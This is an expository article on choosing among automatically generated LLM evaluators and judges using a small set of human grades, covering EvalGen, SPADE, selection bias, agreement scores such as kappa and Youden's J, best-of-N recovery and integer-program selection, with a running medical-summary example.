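# Choosing among automatically generated evaluators with a small set of human grades

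## The selection problem and its parts

An automatic evaluator is a procedure that grades the outputs of an AI system so that no person has to read each one. For systems built on language models, some evaluators are short programs. Others are grader prompts, which tell a language model how to grade an output. The model, its grader prompt and its settings are together called a judge. An evaluator of either kind that returns only pass or fail is called an assertion.

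Language models can also write the evaluators. Usually, a model writes many candidate evaluators, a person grades a few outputs (for example, as good or bad, or from 1 to 5), and software keeps the candidate that agrees best with these human grades. The quality of that candidate depends on how much a few grades can reveal about many candidates.

### Why a model writes the evaluators, and writes several

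People can grade outputs themselves, but slowly. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds evaluators from human feedback, treats human evaluation as the gold standard for open-ended tasks but too costly to repeat for every prototype. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025), the practitioner Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks on labels and evaluators, then ran dozens of experiments in the next two weeks, which would have been impossible if people had to regrade outputs after every change.

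Writing evaluators by hand is hard too. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on experience at LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. Developers there struggled to foresee how a model would fail, and many had little programming experience. SPADE therefore has GPT-4 read successive versions of a developer's prompt, because an instruction added late, such as one that forbids any mention of race, often marks a failure the developer has seen. GPT-4 then writes Python functions that check for these failures. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar method into an interactive tool, EvalGen, and reports a study of nine practitioners using it. One described "writer's block" when thinking up checks unaided, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched their own.

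Generating one candidate per criterion would take less work, but any single candidate may be bad. The code may not run, or it may check the wrong thing. GPT-4, which also wrote EvalGen's candidates, sometimes called library functions that do not exist. To check an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, it wrote functions that searched the output for phrases like "unrelated". Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine applications with 15 to 106 candidates each. They found that keeping every candidate meant rejecting every good output, because at least one function always crashed or set a condition that no output met.

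Crashes matter less now because models of late 2026 write far better code than GPT-4 did, and the 2025 version of *AutoMetrics* already describes a step that runs each generated program on a sample and has a model repair it once if it fails. Software can detect a crash without any human grades, but finding a function that runs and checks the wrong thing requires comparing its verdicts with a person's.

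Generated evaluators differ more when the criteria are vague. To check that a response is concise, SPADE's model may write one function with a limit of three sentences, another with a limit of 25 words, and a third that asks a language model. All three may be valid code, but only the developer knows which limit was meant, and the selection method has to learn it from the grades.

The weak point of grader prompts is their wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 880 items to 25 judge models under pairs of instructions meant to differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated instructions unchanged, to subtract each model's disagreement with itself. Beyond that noise, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions of fact and 18.1 points on ratings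 of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop for coherence shrank to 7.4 points when they collapsed the scale to high and low. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 4% of its verdicts on fact and 26% of its coherence ratings under new wording, compared with 1% and 8% under the same wording. Nobody independent checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the effect may come from differences in meaning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test with two judges and ten questions, in which a second prompt template reversed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases.

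These figures also limit how much choosing between rewordings can help. When two grader prompts produce the same pass-or-fail verdict on an output, both match the human grade or both miss it, so their agreement with people can differ by no more than the share of outputs on which their verdicts differ. For Claude Opus 4.7 on questions of fact, that limit is 4 points on average, and the actual difference is smaller if some of the changed verdicts correct errors while others introduce them. Selecting from a pool of paraphrases therefore gains little when the judge is steady and the criterion is pass-or-fail. There is more to gain when the candidates differ in substance, such as in a threshold or in the interpretation of a criterion.

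### A running example: 84 medical conversations

In one small EvalGen test, Shankar and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model already modest at the time, extract six items from each of 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations: chief complaint, history of present illness, physical examination, symptoms, new or changed medications, and follow-up instructions. The prompt asked for a bulleted list of around 150 words, with a key for each item and without the patient's name, age, gender or ID. A fixed prompt like this one, which software fills with one input after another, is a simple pipeline. Two of the researchers graded all 84 outputs and marked 27 as bad, often because they included personal information.

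They set three criteria: word count, presence of the six keys, and absence of personal data. Code would check the first two, and a language model would check the third. EvalGen then received only 16 of the 84 grades, since few users would grade 80 outputs in one sitting. For each criterion, it kept the candidate that agreed best with those grades. These 16 outputs are the graded sample, meaning the human-graded outputs used to choose an evaluator. A random draw of 16 would contain about five bad outputs.

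A candidate for the six keys might look like this (an illustration, not EvalGen's own code):

```python
def has_six_keys(output: str) -> bool:
    keys = ["chief complaint", "history of present illness",
            "physical examination", "symptoms",
            "new medications", "follow-up instructions"]
    text = output.lower()
    return all(key in text for key in keys)
```

The function can pass an output that has no entry for symptoms, because the word "symptoms" may appear in the history of the illness. A stricter candidate could look for "symptoms:" at the start of a bullet, but it would wrongly fail an output whose bullet begins "Symptoms experienced by the patient:".

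For personal data, a grader prompt might read as follows (again an illustration):

> Below is a summary of a medical visit. Check whether it reveals the patient's name, age, gender or ID number. The phrase "the patient" is acceptable. Answer PASS if the summary reveals none of these and FAIL if it reveals any. Summary: {output}

The difficulty here is deciding what counts as revealing. "She reports chest pain" implies a gender without stating it. Under one candidate, the judge might fail such a sentence, and under another, pass it. The person's grades can settle the matter only if the graded sample includes a similar case. Even then the evidence is indirect, because EvalGen's users give each output as a whole a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a bad grade doesn't show which criterion the output failed.

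### The problem in symbols

Suppose a criterion has $K$ candidates, $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and a person has graded $n$ outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with grades $y_1, \dots, y_n$. For pass-or-fail grades, the observed agreement of candidate $k$ is the share of graded outputs on which its verdict matches the person's:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f_k(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Its true agreement, $A_k$, is the agreement with human grades that it would show over all outputs of the kind it will meet in use. Nobody can compute $A_k$, since most of those outputs do not exist yet. A selection rule turns the observed agreements into a choice, and the simplest one takes the highest:

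$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \hat{A}_k$$

Overfitting means fitting an evaluator, or the choice of one, to chance features of the graded sample, which raises its score on that sample but not its true agreement. Selection bias is the amount by which the chosen evaluator's score on the graded sample exceeds its true agreement because the rule picked it for that score. It equals the average of $\hat{A}_{\hat{k}} - A_{\hat{k}}$ over many samples. Regret is the gap in true agreement between the best candidate in the pool and the chosen evaluator, $\max_k A_k - A_{\hat{k}}$.

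Selection bias can occur with or without regret. In an invented example, candidate P matches 14 of 16 grades (87.5%) and candidate Q matches 13 (81.25%), while their true agreements are 80% and 84%. The rule picks P because it matches one more grade. P's score is 7.5 points too high, and the regret is 4 points. If the true agreements were swapped, P would be the better candidate and the regret would be zero, but its score would still be 3.5 points too high. Fresh grades would correct the inflated score in both cases, but they could lead to choosing Q in the first case only if someone had kept Q and tested it on them too.

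Good and bad luck in the sample cancel out on average for a candidate fixed in advance, but not for the winner, because good luck helped it win. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general result that the expected true value of the best-scoring candidate lies closer to the pool's average than its measured value does.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the settings of a simple classifier on 1,000 random samples of 64 data points each. The error they estimated from the samples kept falling, on average, but the true error, which they could calculate because they had generated the data, began to rise after 30 to 40 steps. Adaptive search resembles this tuning, because a model writes new candidate evaluators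 in response to how earlier ones scored on the same grades. Completing the pool before anyone looks at a score at least limits the number of tries to $K$.

A team can also skip selection and use a default evaluator, usually a judge given the same instructions as the human graders. Its score has no selection bias because the team didn't choose it based on that score.

The notation treats the grades as fixed, but people may change their criteria as they grade. In the EvalGen study, five of the nine practitioners added or reinterpreted criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift.

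### Three jobs for the same grades

Human grades can be used to help create candidate evaluators, choose among them, and measure the chosen one. They help create candidates when the model that writes evaluators is given graded outputs, or when a grader prompt includes graded outputs as examples. EvalGen did neither, and several of its users asked for both. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan and colleagues describe a system that generates 17 candidates per run by default, including a judge whose prompt contains human-rated examples. The system tries five random sets of examples and keeps the one that brings the judge's scores closest to the human ratings, so some selection takes place before the candidates are compared with one another.

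To measure the chosen evaluator, a team needs a held-out set of graded outputs that it uses only for that purpose, not to generate or select evaluators. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends drawing examples for the judge's prompt from about 20% of the graded outputs, using 40% to improve the judge, and keeping 40% for one final test. Yan suggests using 75% to develop the judge and 25% to test it. In the social sciences, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, likewise tell researchers never to use evaluation labels in prompt examples.

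The central risk is to use one set of grades for all three jobs, because errors introduced by one job can then go undetected in the next. Suppose a grader prompt includes all 16 graded medical outputs as examples, along with their grades. A judge with that prompt can match all 16 grades by looking up each output in the prompt. The selection rule prefers it to a candidate that is better at judging personal data but matches only 14 grades. A final measurement on the same 16 outputs gives 100% again, which could reflect either copying or good judgement.

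Leaving graded outputs out of the prompts removes the copying but not the selection bias. EvalGen shows users a report card that compares the chosen assertions with the same grades used to choose them. Shankar and colleagues, unlike a user, had grades for all 84 outputs, and they found that the chosen assertions caught only a third of the bad outputs in the full set.

Using separate sets requires more human grades, which the method is meant to save. OpenAI's proportions would divide the 16 medical grades into about three for examples, six for choosing an evaluator and seven for the final test, with roughly two bad outputs in each of the two larger sets. Yan advises collecting at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more graded outputs, while the medical example has 27 failures in all.

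## Scores that measure agreement with human grades

The observed agreement $\hat{A}_k$ counts every mismatch with a person's grades equally, whether a pass-or-fail evaluator passes a bad output or fails a good one. Other scores weight these two errors differently, so the choice of score can change which candidate scores highest.

### One set of verdicts, several scores

Take a sample of 16 summaries from the medical example, 5 of them graded bad and 11 graded good. Suppose the pool contains two grader prompts for personal data. The lenient one fails a summary only if it states a name, age, gender or ID. The strict one also fails a summary that merely implies the patient's gender. Here are invented verdicts for both, with F for fail and P for pass:

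| Grader prompt | 5 bad outputs | 11 good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | F F P P P | P P P P P P P P P P P |
| Strict | F F F F P | F F F P P P P P P P P |

Accuracy is another name for the observed agreement. The lenient prompt matches 13 of the 16 grades and the strict one matches 12.

Coverage ($C$) is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator fails. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that it fails:

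$$C = \frac{\text{bad outputs failed}}{\text{all bad outputs}} \qquad \text{FFR} = \frac{\text{good outputs failed}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

Shankar and colleagues combine the two in EvalGen's alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-\text{FFR})}{C + (1-\text{FFR})}$$

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two numbers and is zero if either is zero, so an assertion that passes everything scores zero. The lenient prompt has a coverage of 0.4 and no false failures, which gives 0.8/1.4, or 57%. The same formula applies to several assertions used together, with an output counted as failed if any of them fails it.

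Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the evaluator kept its overall failure rate but handed out its verdicts at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The person failed 5 of the 16 outputs, and the lenient prompt failed 2. If they graded independently at those rates, they would agree on a fail with probability 5/16 × 2/16 and on a pass with probability 11/16 × 14/16, for a total of 0.64. The lenient prompt's kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

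Rank correlations measure whether the evaluator and the person put outputs in the same order. Kendall's tau works on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if both put the same output higher, and discordant if they disagree about which is higher. The usual version, tau-b, adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\sqrt{U_h\,U_e}}$$

Here $N_c$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $U_h$ is the number of pairs to which the person gave different grades, and $U_e$ is the number to which the evaluator did. The lenient prompt has 2 × 11 = 22 concordant pairs and no discordant ones. With $U_h$ = 5 × 11 and $U_e$ = 2 × 14, its tau-b is 0.56. Spearman's rho replaces each grade with its rank, $R_h$ for the person and $R_e$ for the evaluator, lets tied outputs share their average rank, and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks:

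$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_h, R_e)}{\sigma_{R_h}\,\sigma_{R_e}}$$

The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal on pass-or-fail verdicts, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) explains in a comparison of agreement measures. Reporting more than one of them adds nothing unless the grades have more than two levels.

| Score | Lenient | Strict | Pass everything |
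|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Coverage | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| False failure rate | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Alignment | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.478 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau-b, Spearman's rho | 0.56 | 0.49 | undefined |

The lenient prompt has higher accuracy, and the strict one has higher alignment. Their kappas are nearly equal. The lenient prompt also has the higher correlation, but that score understates how trustworthy its failing grades are, since both outputs it fails are bad. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) points out that the correlation between two yes-or-no variables usually cannot reach 1, because its limits depend on how often each one occurs. When 5 outputs are bad, an assertion that fails only 2 can have a correlation of at most 0.56, which is the lenient prompt's score.

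### How coarse the scores are

With five bad outputs, coverage can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so at least two of the seven candidates must have the same coverage. Alignment depends on coverage, so it also changes in large steps. If the lenient prompt caught one more bad output, its alignment would rise from 57% to 75%, almost level with the strict prompt's, and if it caught one fewer, it would fall to 33%.

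The false failure rate moves in steps of 9 percentage points because there are 11 good outputs. EvalGen lets users cap this rate when it picks assertions, and with such a sample, a 10% cap allows an assertion to fail at most one good output. An assertion that fails two has an observed rate of 18% and is excluded, even if its rate over all outputs would be 8%.

Five bad outputs are also too few for the observed coverage to be reliably close to the true one. EvalGen's final assertions caught 9 of the 27 bad medical outputs, or 33%. If someone had fixed those assertions in advance and tested them on five of the 27 drawn at random, about 19% of draws would include three or more of the nine, for an observed coverage of at least 60%. Another 11% would include none. The number of bad outputs in a random sample of 16 also varies, mostly between three and seven, so the size of the steps in observed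 coverage depends on the draw too.

### What guessing would score

A score of 48% sounds like half marks, but its meaning depends on what an evaluator could get without looking at the outputs. Imagine an assertion that fails each output with probability $q$, whatever the output contains. It fails a share $q$ of the bad outputs and the same share of the good ones, on average. With $C = \text{FFR} = q$, the alignment formula reduces to

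$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2q(1-q)}{q + (1-q)} = 2q(1-q)$$

A coin flip, with $q = 0.5$, gets an alignment of about 50%. On 84 outputs the average drops to about 49%, because chance differences between coverage and one minus the false failure rate lower their harmonic mean. For the medical pipeline, Shankar and colleagues report a coverage of 0.33, a false failure rate of 0.10 and an alignment of 48.29%, which is below the coin flip.

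The coin flip gets its score by rejecting half of the good outputs, which few teams would accept, so the comparison doesn't make EvalGen's assertions worse than random. It does show that an alignment of 48% is not, by itself, evidence that an evaluator has learned anything. A fairer comparison is with a random assertion that has the same false failure rate. With $q = 0.1$, it would have an alignment of only 18% and would catch 10% of the bad outputs. EvalGen's assertions caught 33%, so they do carry information about the grades.

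Alignment can also mislead when false failure rates differ, because the chance level changes with the false failure rate. Shankar and colleagues ran a second test on descriptions of 100 Amazon products, 49 of them bad. SPADE, the fully automatic baseline, had a coverage of 0.49 and a false failure rate of 0.39, for an alignment of 54.35%. A random assertion with the same false failure rate would get about 48%, so SPADE was about 7 points above chance. EvalGen's assertions on the medical data had a lower alignment, 48.29%, but were 30 points above chance. On the product data, EvalGen's assertions had a coverage of 0.73 at the same false failure rate as SPADE's, for an alignment of 66.46%.

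A score with a fixed chance level avoids this problem. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = C - \text{FFR}$$

Random verdicts have an expected J of 0 for every $q$. Balanced accuracy, $(J+1)/2$, rescales J so that guessing gets 50% on average. EvalGen's medical assertions have a higher J than SPADE's product assertions (0.23 versus 0.10) but a lower alignment.

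The chance level of plain accuracy also varies with the share of bad outputs, and is highest when they are rare. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 outputs break a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the other outputs. Another catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Passing every output would give 91.7% accuracy, higher than either judge.

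Kappa subtracts chance agreement, which can change which judge ranks first, even among strong judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, including frontier models of April 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy (96.4%, against 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa (0.875, against 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The accuracy gap is about three items.

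Their headline result is that accuracy exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. The best judge had an accuracy of 85% and a kappa of 0.51, but with two equally common labels, 85% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The accuracy figures leave out the comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference.

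Kappa also becomes hard to interpret when failures are rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement. The paper attributes this to a known paradox of chance-corrected scores, but the low scores may instead reflect real errors. If 2 of 100 outputs are bad and a judge fails two others instead, it agrees with the person on 96% of outputs, chance agreement is 96.08%, and kappa is −0.02. The judge has missed every violation, so it deserves the low kappa. In general, kappa is negative only if the evaluator fails a smaller share of the bad outputs than of the good ones. Two bad outputs are too few, though, to show whether the judge can't detect such violations or missed these two by chance.

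### High correlation with different grades

An evaluator can rank outputs in the same order as a person and still give them different grades. Suppose a person grades four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an evaluator grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both rank correlations are 1, but none of the grades match and kappa is −0.23.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, October 2025) looked for this pattern in 54 judge models, from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges compared 1,994 generated answers with reference answers. Three trained annotators had graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average grade, and 36 judges passed it. The second test compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. A judge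 passed if its average was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Of the 36 judges, 27 also passed this test. The nine that failed it included GPT-4o (correlation 0.818, kappa 0.728) and the chat version of GPT-5 (correlation 0.809, kappa 0.720).

Nine of the 36 judges with correlations above 0.80 failed the second test, so a correlation that high did not guarantee human-like agreement. The result is weaker evidence that the two scores rank judges differently, because those nine had the lowest correlations of the 36, and a correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have left the same 27. Han and colleagues also describe a hypothetical judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, but the lowest kappa among the 36 was 0.709. The cutoff in the second test is also somewhat arbitrary. Its standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and 33 judges would have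 passed if the test had allowed 1.96 standard deviations.

All 54 judges had the same grading instructions, which may have kept their strictness similar. Generated grader prompts often differ in how strictly they grade, as the lenient and strict prompts do, so correlation and agreement could diverge more among them than they did here.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to one question and uses a judge to pick the best. The correlation between the judge's grades and human grades, computed over all questions together, can be a poor guide to how well the judge picks. Suppose a person grades two answers to one question 4 and 5, and two answers to another question 1 and 2. A judge gives 5 to both answers in the first pair and 1 to both in the second. The correlation over the four answers is 0.95, but the judge's grades don't help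 the system choose between the answers to either question.

A study from March 2026 measured this effect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The study's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

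$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{best}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $\bar{O}$ is the average reference score of the answers that the method picks. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers, but 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when a random pick from four would succeed about 25% of the time.

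Two things limited it. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores and four fifths of that in the reference scores, and these differences don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but did not make the judge any better at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling the scores of five judges to fit the reference scores better, while keeping the scores in the same order, raised the judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

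The reference scores are probably not human grades. The study takes them from an earlier pipeline without saying who produced them, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a similar Chatbot Arena benchmark whose reference scores came from GPT-5. The source of the scores doesn't change the arithmetic of the gap, but the 21% shouldn't be read as a measure of how well GPT-5 matches people. The figure also varies a lot with the setup. In a 40-prompt pilot in the same study, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% when it scored answers separately.

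For selecting a judge, the most useful part is a comparison of five models on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ranking the five judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, while within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. A team that chose by overall correlation would have picked the right judge here, but it could still have expected too much from that judge or trusted a pool in which even the best candidate was poor. The five judges also differ greatly in strength, so they are easier to rank than candidates that share a model and differ only in their grader prompts.

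Asking the judge to compare answers directly can raise or lower recovery. On 7,000 pairs, it cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when judges compared all four answers for a prompt with one another, recovery fell from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 in the small pilot and from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts.

### Matching the score to the use

The right score depends on what the evaluator is for, so a team has to decide that before choosing a score. If the evaluator will block outputs, the score should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. On the 16 summaries, the lenient prompt lets three bad ones through and blocks no good ones, while the strict prompt lets one bad one through and blocks three good ones. The strict prompt is better if letting a bad summary through does more than 1.5 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is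 probably true when bad summaries leak patients' personal data. Choosing by accuracy would then give the wrong prompt, because accuracy counts the two errors equally.

Comparing two versions of a system is a different job. If a share $x$ of a version's outputs is bad, the evaluator will fail a share

$$y = C\,x + \text{FFR}\,(1-x)$$

so a true difference of $\Delta x$ between versions shows up as $J\,\Delta x$. With the lenient prompt, a 10-point improvement looks like 4 points, and with the strict one, 5.3. This is the main argument of Collot and colleagues for J and balanced accuracy. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges whose task was to rank five models. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common score that combines coverage with the share of failed outputs that are really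 bad. They drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and real candidates would be harder to separate.

A larger J does not always make a comparison more reliable, because reliability also depends on the noise in $y$. The strict prompt fails 44% of the outputs and the lenient one 12.5%, and a failure rate near one half varies more from sample to sample. If the rates in the table are true, the strict prompt would need about 30% more outputs than the lenient one to detect the same small improvement. Correlation favors the lenient prompt, so it gives the better order here. The simulation did not test correlation or kappa.

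If the evaluator will choose among several answers to the same input, the score has to compare answers within each input, as recovery does. That requires people to grade more than one answer per input. The medical data has only one summary for each of its 84 transcripts, so no score computed from those grades could show whether an evaluator can choose well among summaries of the same transcript.

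## Choosing from a fixed pool of candidates

A score ranks the candidates, but a team still needs a rule for which to keep. The team can keep one evaluator or several, and it can test every candidate equally or drop weak ones early. With a fixed pool, it uses the grades only to choose among existing candidates, not to change them or add new ones.

### The top scorer under a limit

EvalGen keeps one assertion per criterion. GPT-4 writes several candidates for each criterion, and the software runs each new candidate on all the outputs and discards any that crash. Meanwhile the user grades outputs. After each grade, EvalGen recalculates every candidate's alignment. When the user stops, it keeps the candidate with the highest alignment among those whose false failure rate does not exceed a limit $\tau$:

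$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k:\ \text{FFR}_k \le \tau} \text{alignment}_k$$

The limit on how many good outputs a candidate may fail can rule out the candidate with the highest alignment. On the 16 invented medical grades, the strict prompt for personal data has higher alignment than the lenient one (76% to 57%), but it fails 3 of the 11 good outputs (27%). The rule therefore selects the strict prompt if the limit is 30%, but the lenient one if the limit is 20%, as in the EvalGen user study.

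The rule scores each criterion separately, but the user's thumbs-down applies to the whole output. Suppose only one of the five bad summaries is too long. A correct word-count assertion fails only that summary, so its coverage is 20% and its alignment 33%. Another candidate sets the word limit too low and fails the long summary, a summary that is bad for a different reason, and one good summary. Its coverage is 40%, its false failure rate 9% and its alignment 56%, so the rule keeps the wrong word limit. Four of the nine practitioners in the user study asked to grade each criterion separately, which would prevent this error but take more of their time.

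False failures can also add up across criteria. A set of assertions fails at least as many good outputs as its worst member does, and at most the sum of its members' false failures. Three assertions that each fail 10% of the good outputs can together fail from 10% to 30% of them.

A selection rule can't pick a candidate that isn't in the pool. In the user study, everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of a list of people and organizations a model had extracted from tweets. One practitioner wanted the model to skip anything that appeared only as a hashtag, so that "#Nike" would not produce an entry for Nike. Another wanted the entry without the "#" sign. Both got the same assertion, which looked for the "#" character and suited only the second person. Shankar and colleagues report that in such cases all the candidates were wrong in similar ways, however many grades the user gave. The nine practitioners'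 ratings of how well the chosen assertions aligned with their grades averaged 3.8 on a 7-point scale and ranged from 1 to 6.

### The smallest adequate set

SPADE chooses all of a pipeline's assertions together. It looks for the smallest set that catches at least a share $\alpha$ of the bad outputs and fails at most a share $\tau$ of the good ones. Shankar and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if candidate $j$ fails output $i$, and 0 if it passes it. The unknown $x_j$ is 1 if candidate $j$ belongs to the set. In slightly condensed notation, the program is:

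$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum_{j=1}^{K} x_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_i \le \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{ij}\,x_j \quad \text{for every bad output } i \\
& \frac{1}{n_{\text{bad}}}\sum_{i\ \text{bad}} u_i \ \ge\ \alpha \\
& z_i \ge a_{ij}\,x_j \quad \text{for every good output } i \text{ and every candidate } j \\
& \frac{1}{n_{\text{good}}}\sum_{i\ \text{good}} z_i \ \le\ \tau \\
& x_j,\ u_i,\ z_i \in \{0,1\}
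\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint allows $u_i = 1$ only if some chosen assertion fails bad output $i$, so the second sets a minimum for coverage. The third requires $z_i = 1$ if any chosen assertion fails good output $i$, so the fourth caps the false failure rate of the whole set.

The 16 medical grades can illustrate how the program chooses when $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.1. Suppose the pool contains the lenient and strict prompts and two other assertions. One checks for the six keys and fails only the fifth bad output. The other checks word count and fails the third bad output and one good output. The strict prompt exceeds the false-failure limit on its own. The lenient prompt and the keys assertion together catch three of the five bad outputs and fail no good ones. The lenient prompt and the word-count assertion also catch three, but fail one good output. Both pairs meet the limits,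 so the program ranks them equally, although the first is better on these grades. The lenient prompt and both assertions together would catch four bad outputs and fail one good one. The program would not choose this set because it is larger, but EvalGen's rule would keep it because it has one assertion for each criterion.

With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\tau$ = 0, the program contains the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. The cases here are small, and a standard solver took less than a second on average for each of the nine pipelines on which Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE.

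They used about 75 graded outputs per pipeline, with $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.25. For comparison, they also kept every assertion that met the false-failure limit by itself. In four of the nine pipelines, these assertions together exceeded the limit. For a pipeline that suggests outfits, 67 assertions each failed at most 25% of the good outputs, but together they failed 88%. For lecture summaries, 32 such assertions together failed 53%. A team that keeps many assertions therefore has to check their combined false failure rate.

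The integer program met both limits in every pipeline, but this was almost guaranteed because Shankar and colleagues measured the sets on the same grades the program had used to choose them. It is more informative that the program kept only one to four assertions per pipeline. In five pipelines its coverage was between 60% and 68%, just above the minimum. For code reviews, it kept 2 of 44 candidates, and those two caught 10 of the 16 bad outputs.

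Such a small set can miss failures absent from the graded sample. For example, the program dropped an assertion that checked whether a review concerned the right pull request (a proposed change to the code). SPADE therefore has a second version, based on subsumption. A set of assertions subsumes another assertion if that assertion never fails an output that the set passes. For example, a check that an output is a list of at least two items subsumes a check that it is a list. The second version minimizes the number of chosen assertions plus the number of rejected ones that the chosen set does not subsume, under the same two limits. Leaving out an assertion that might catch a new failure therefore adds as much to this total as keeping it.

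GPT-4 listed pairs in which one assertion subsumed another, and on average 82% of those pairs were correct. For code reviews, the second version kept 15 assertions and caught 14 of the 16 bad outputs. Averaged over the nine pipelines, it kept 42% of the candidates and failed 10% of the good outputs, while the simple filter kept 56% and failed 32%. But the grades only weakly support many of the extra assertions. They show that these assertions rarely fail good outputs in the sample, but not that they catch bad ones.

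Redundancy is a problem for judges too. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different prompts or models may add no new information once the other judges' verdicts are known.

### What the comparison of EvalGen and SPADE shows

Shankar and colleagues compared the two systems on the medical summaries and the product descriptions. They first set the false-failure limit at 10% for both tasks, but SPADE found no adequate set for the product descriptions until they raised it to 40%.

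| Task and system | Assertions kept | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Products, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Products, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

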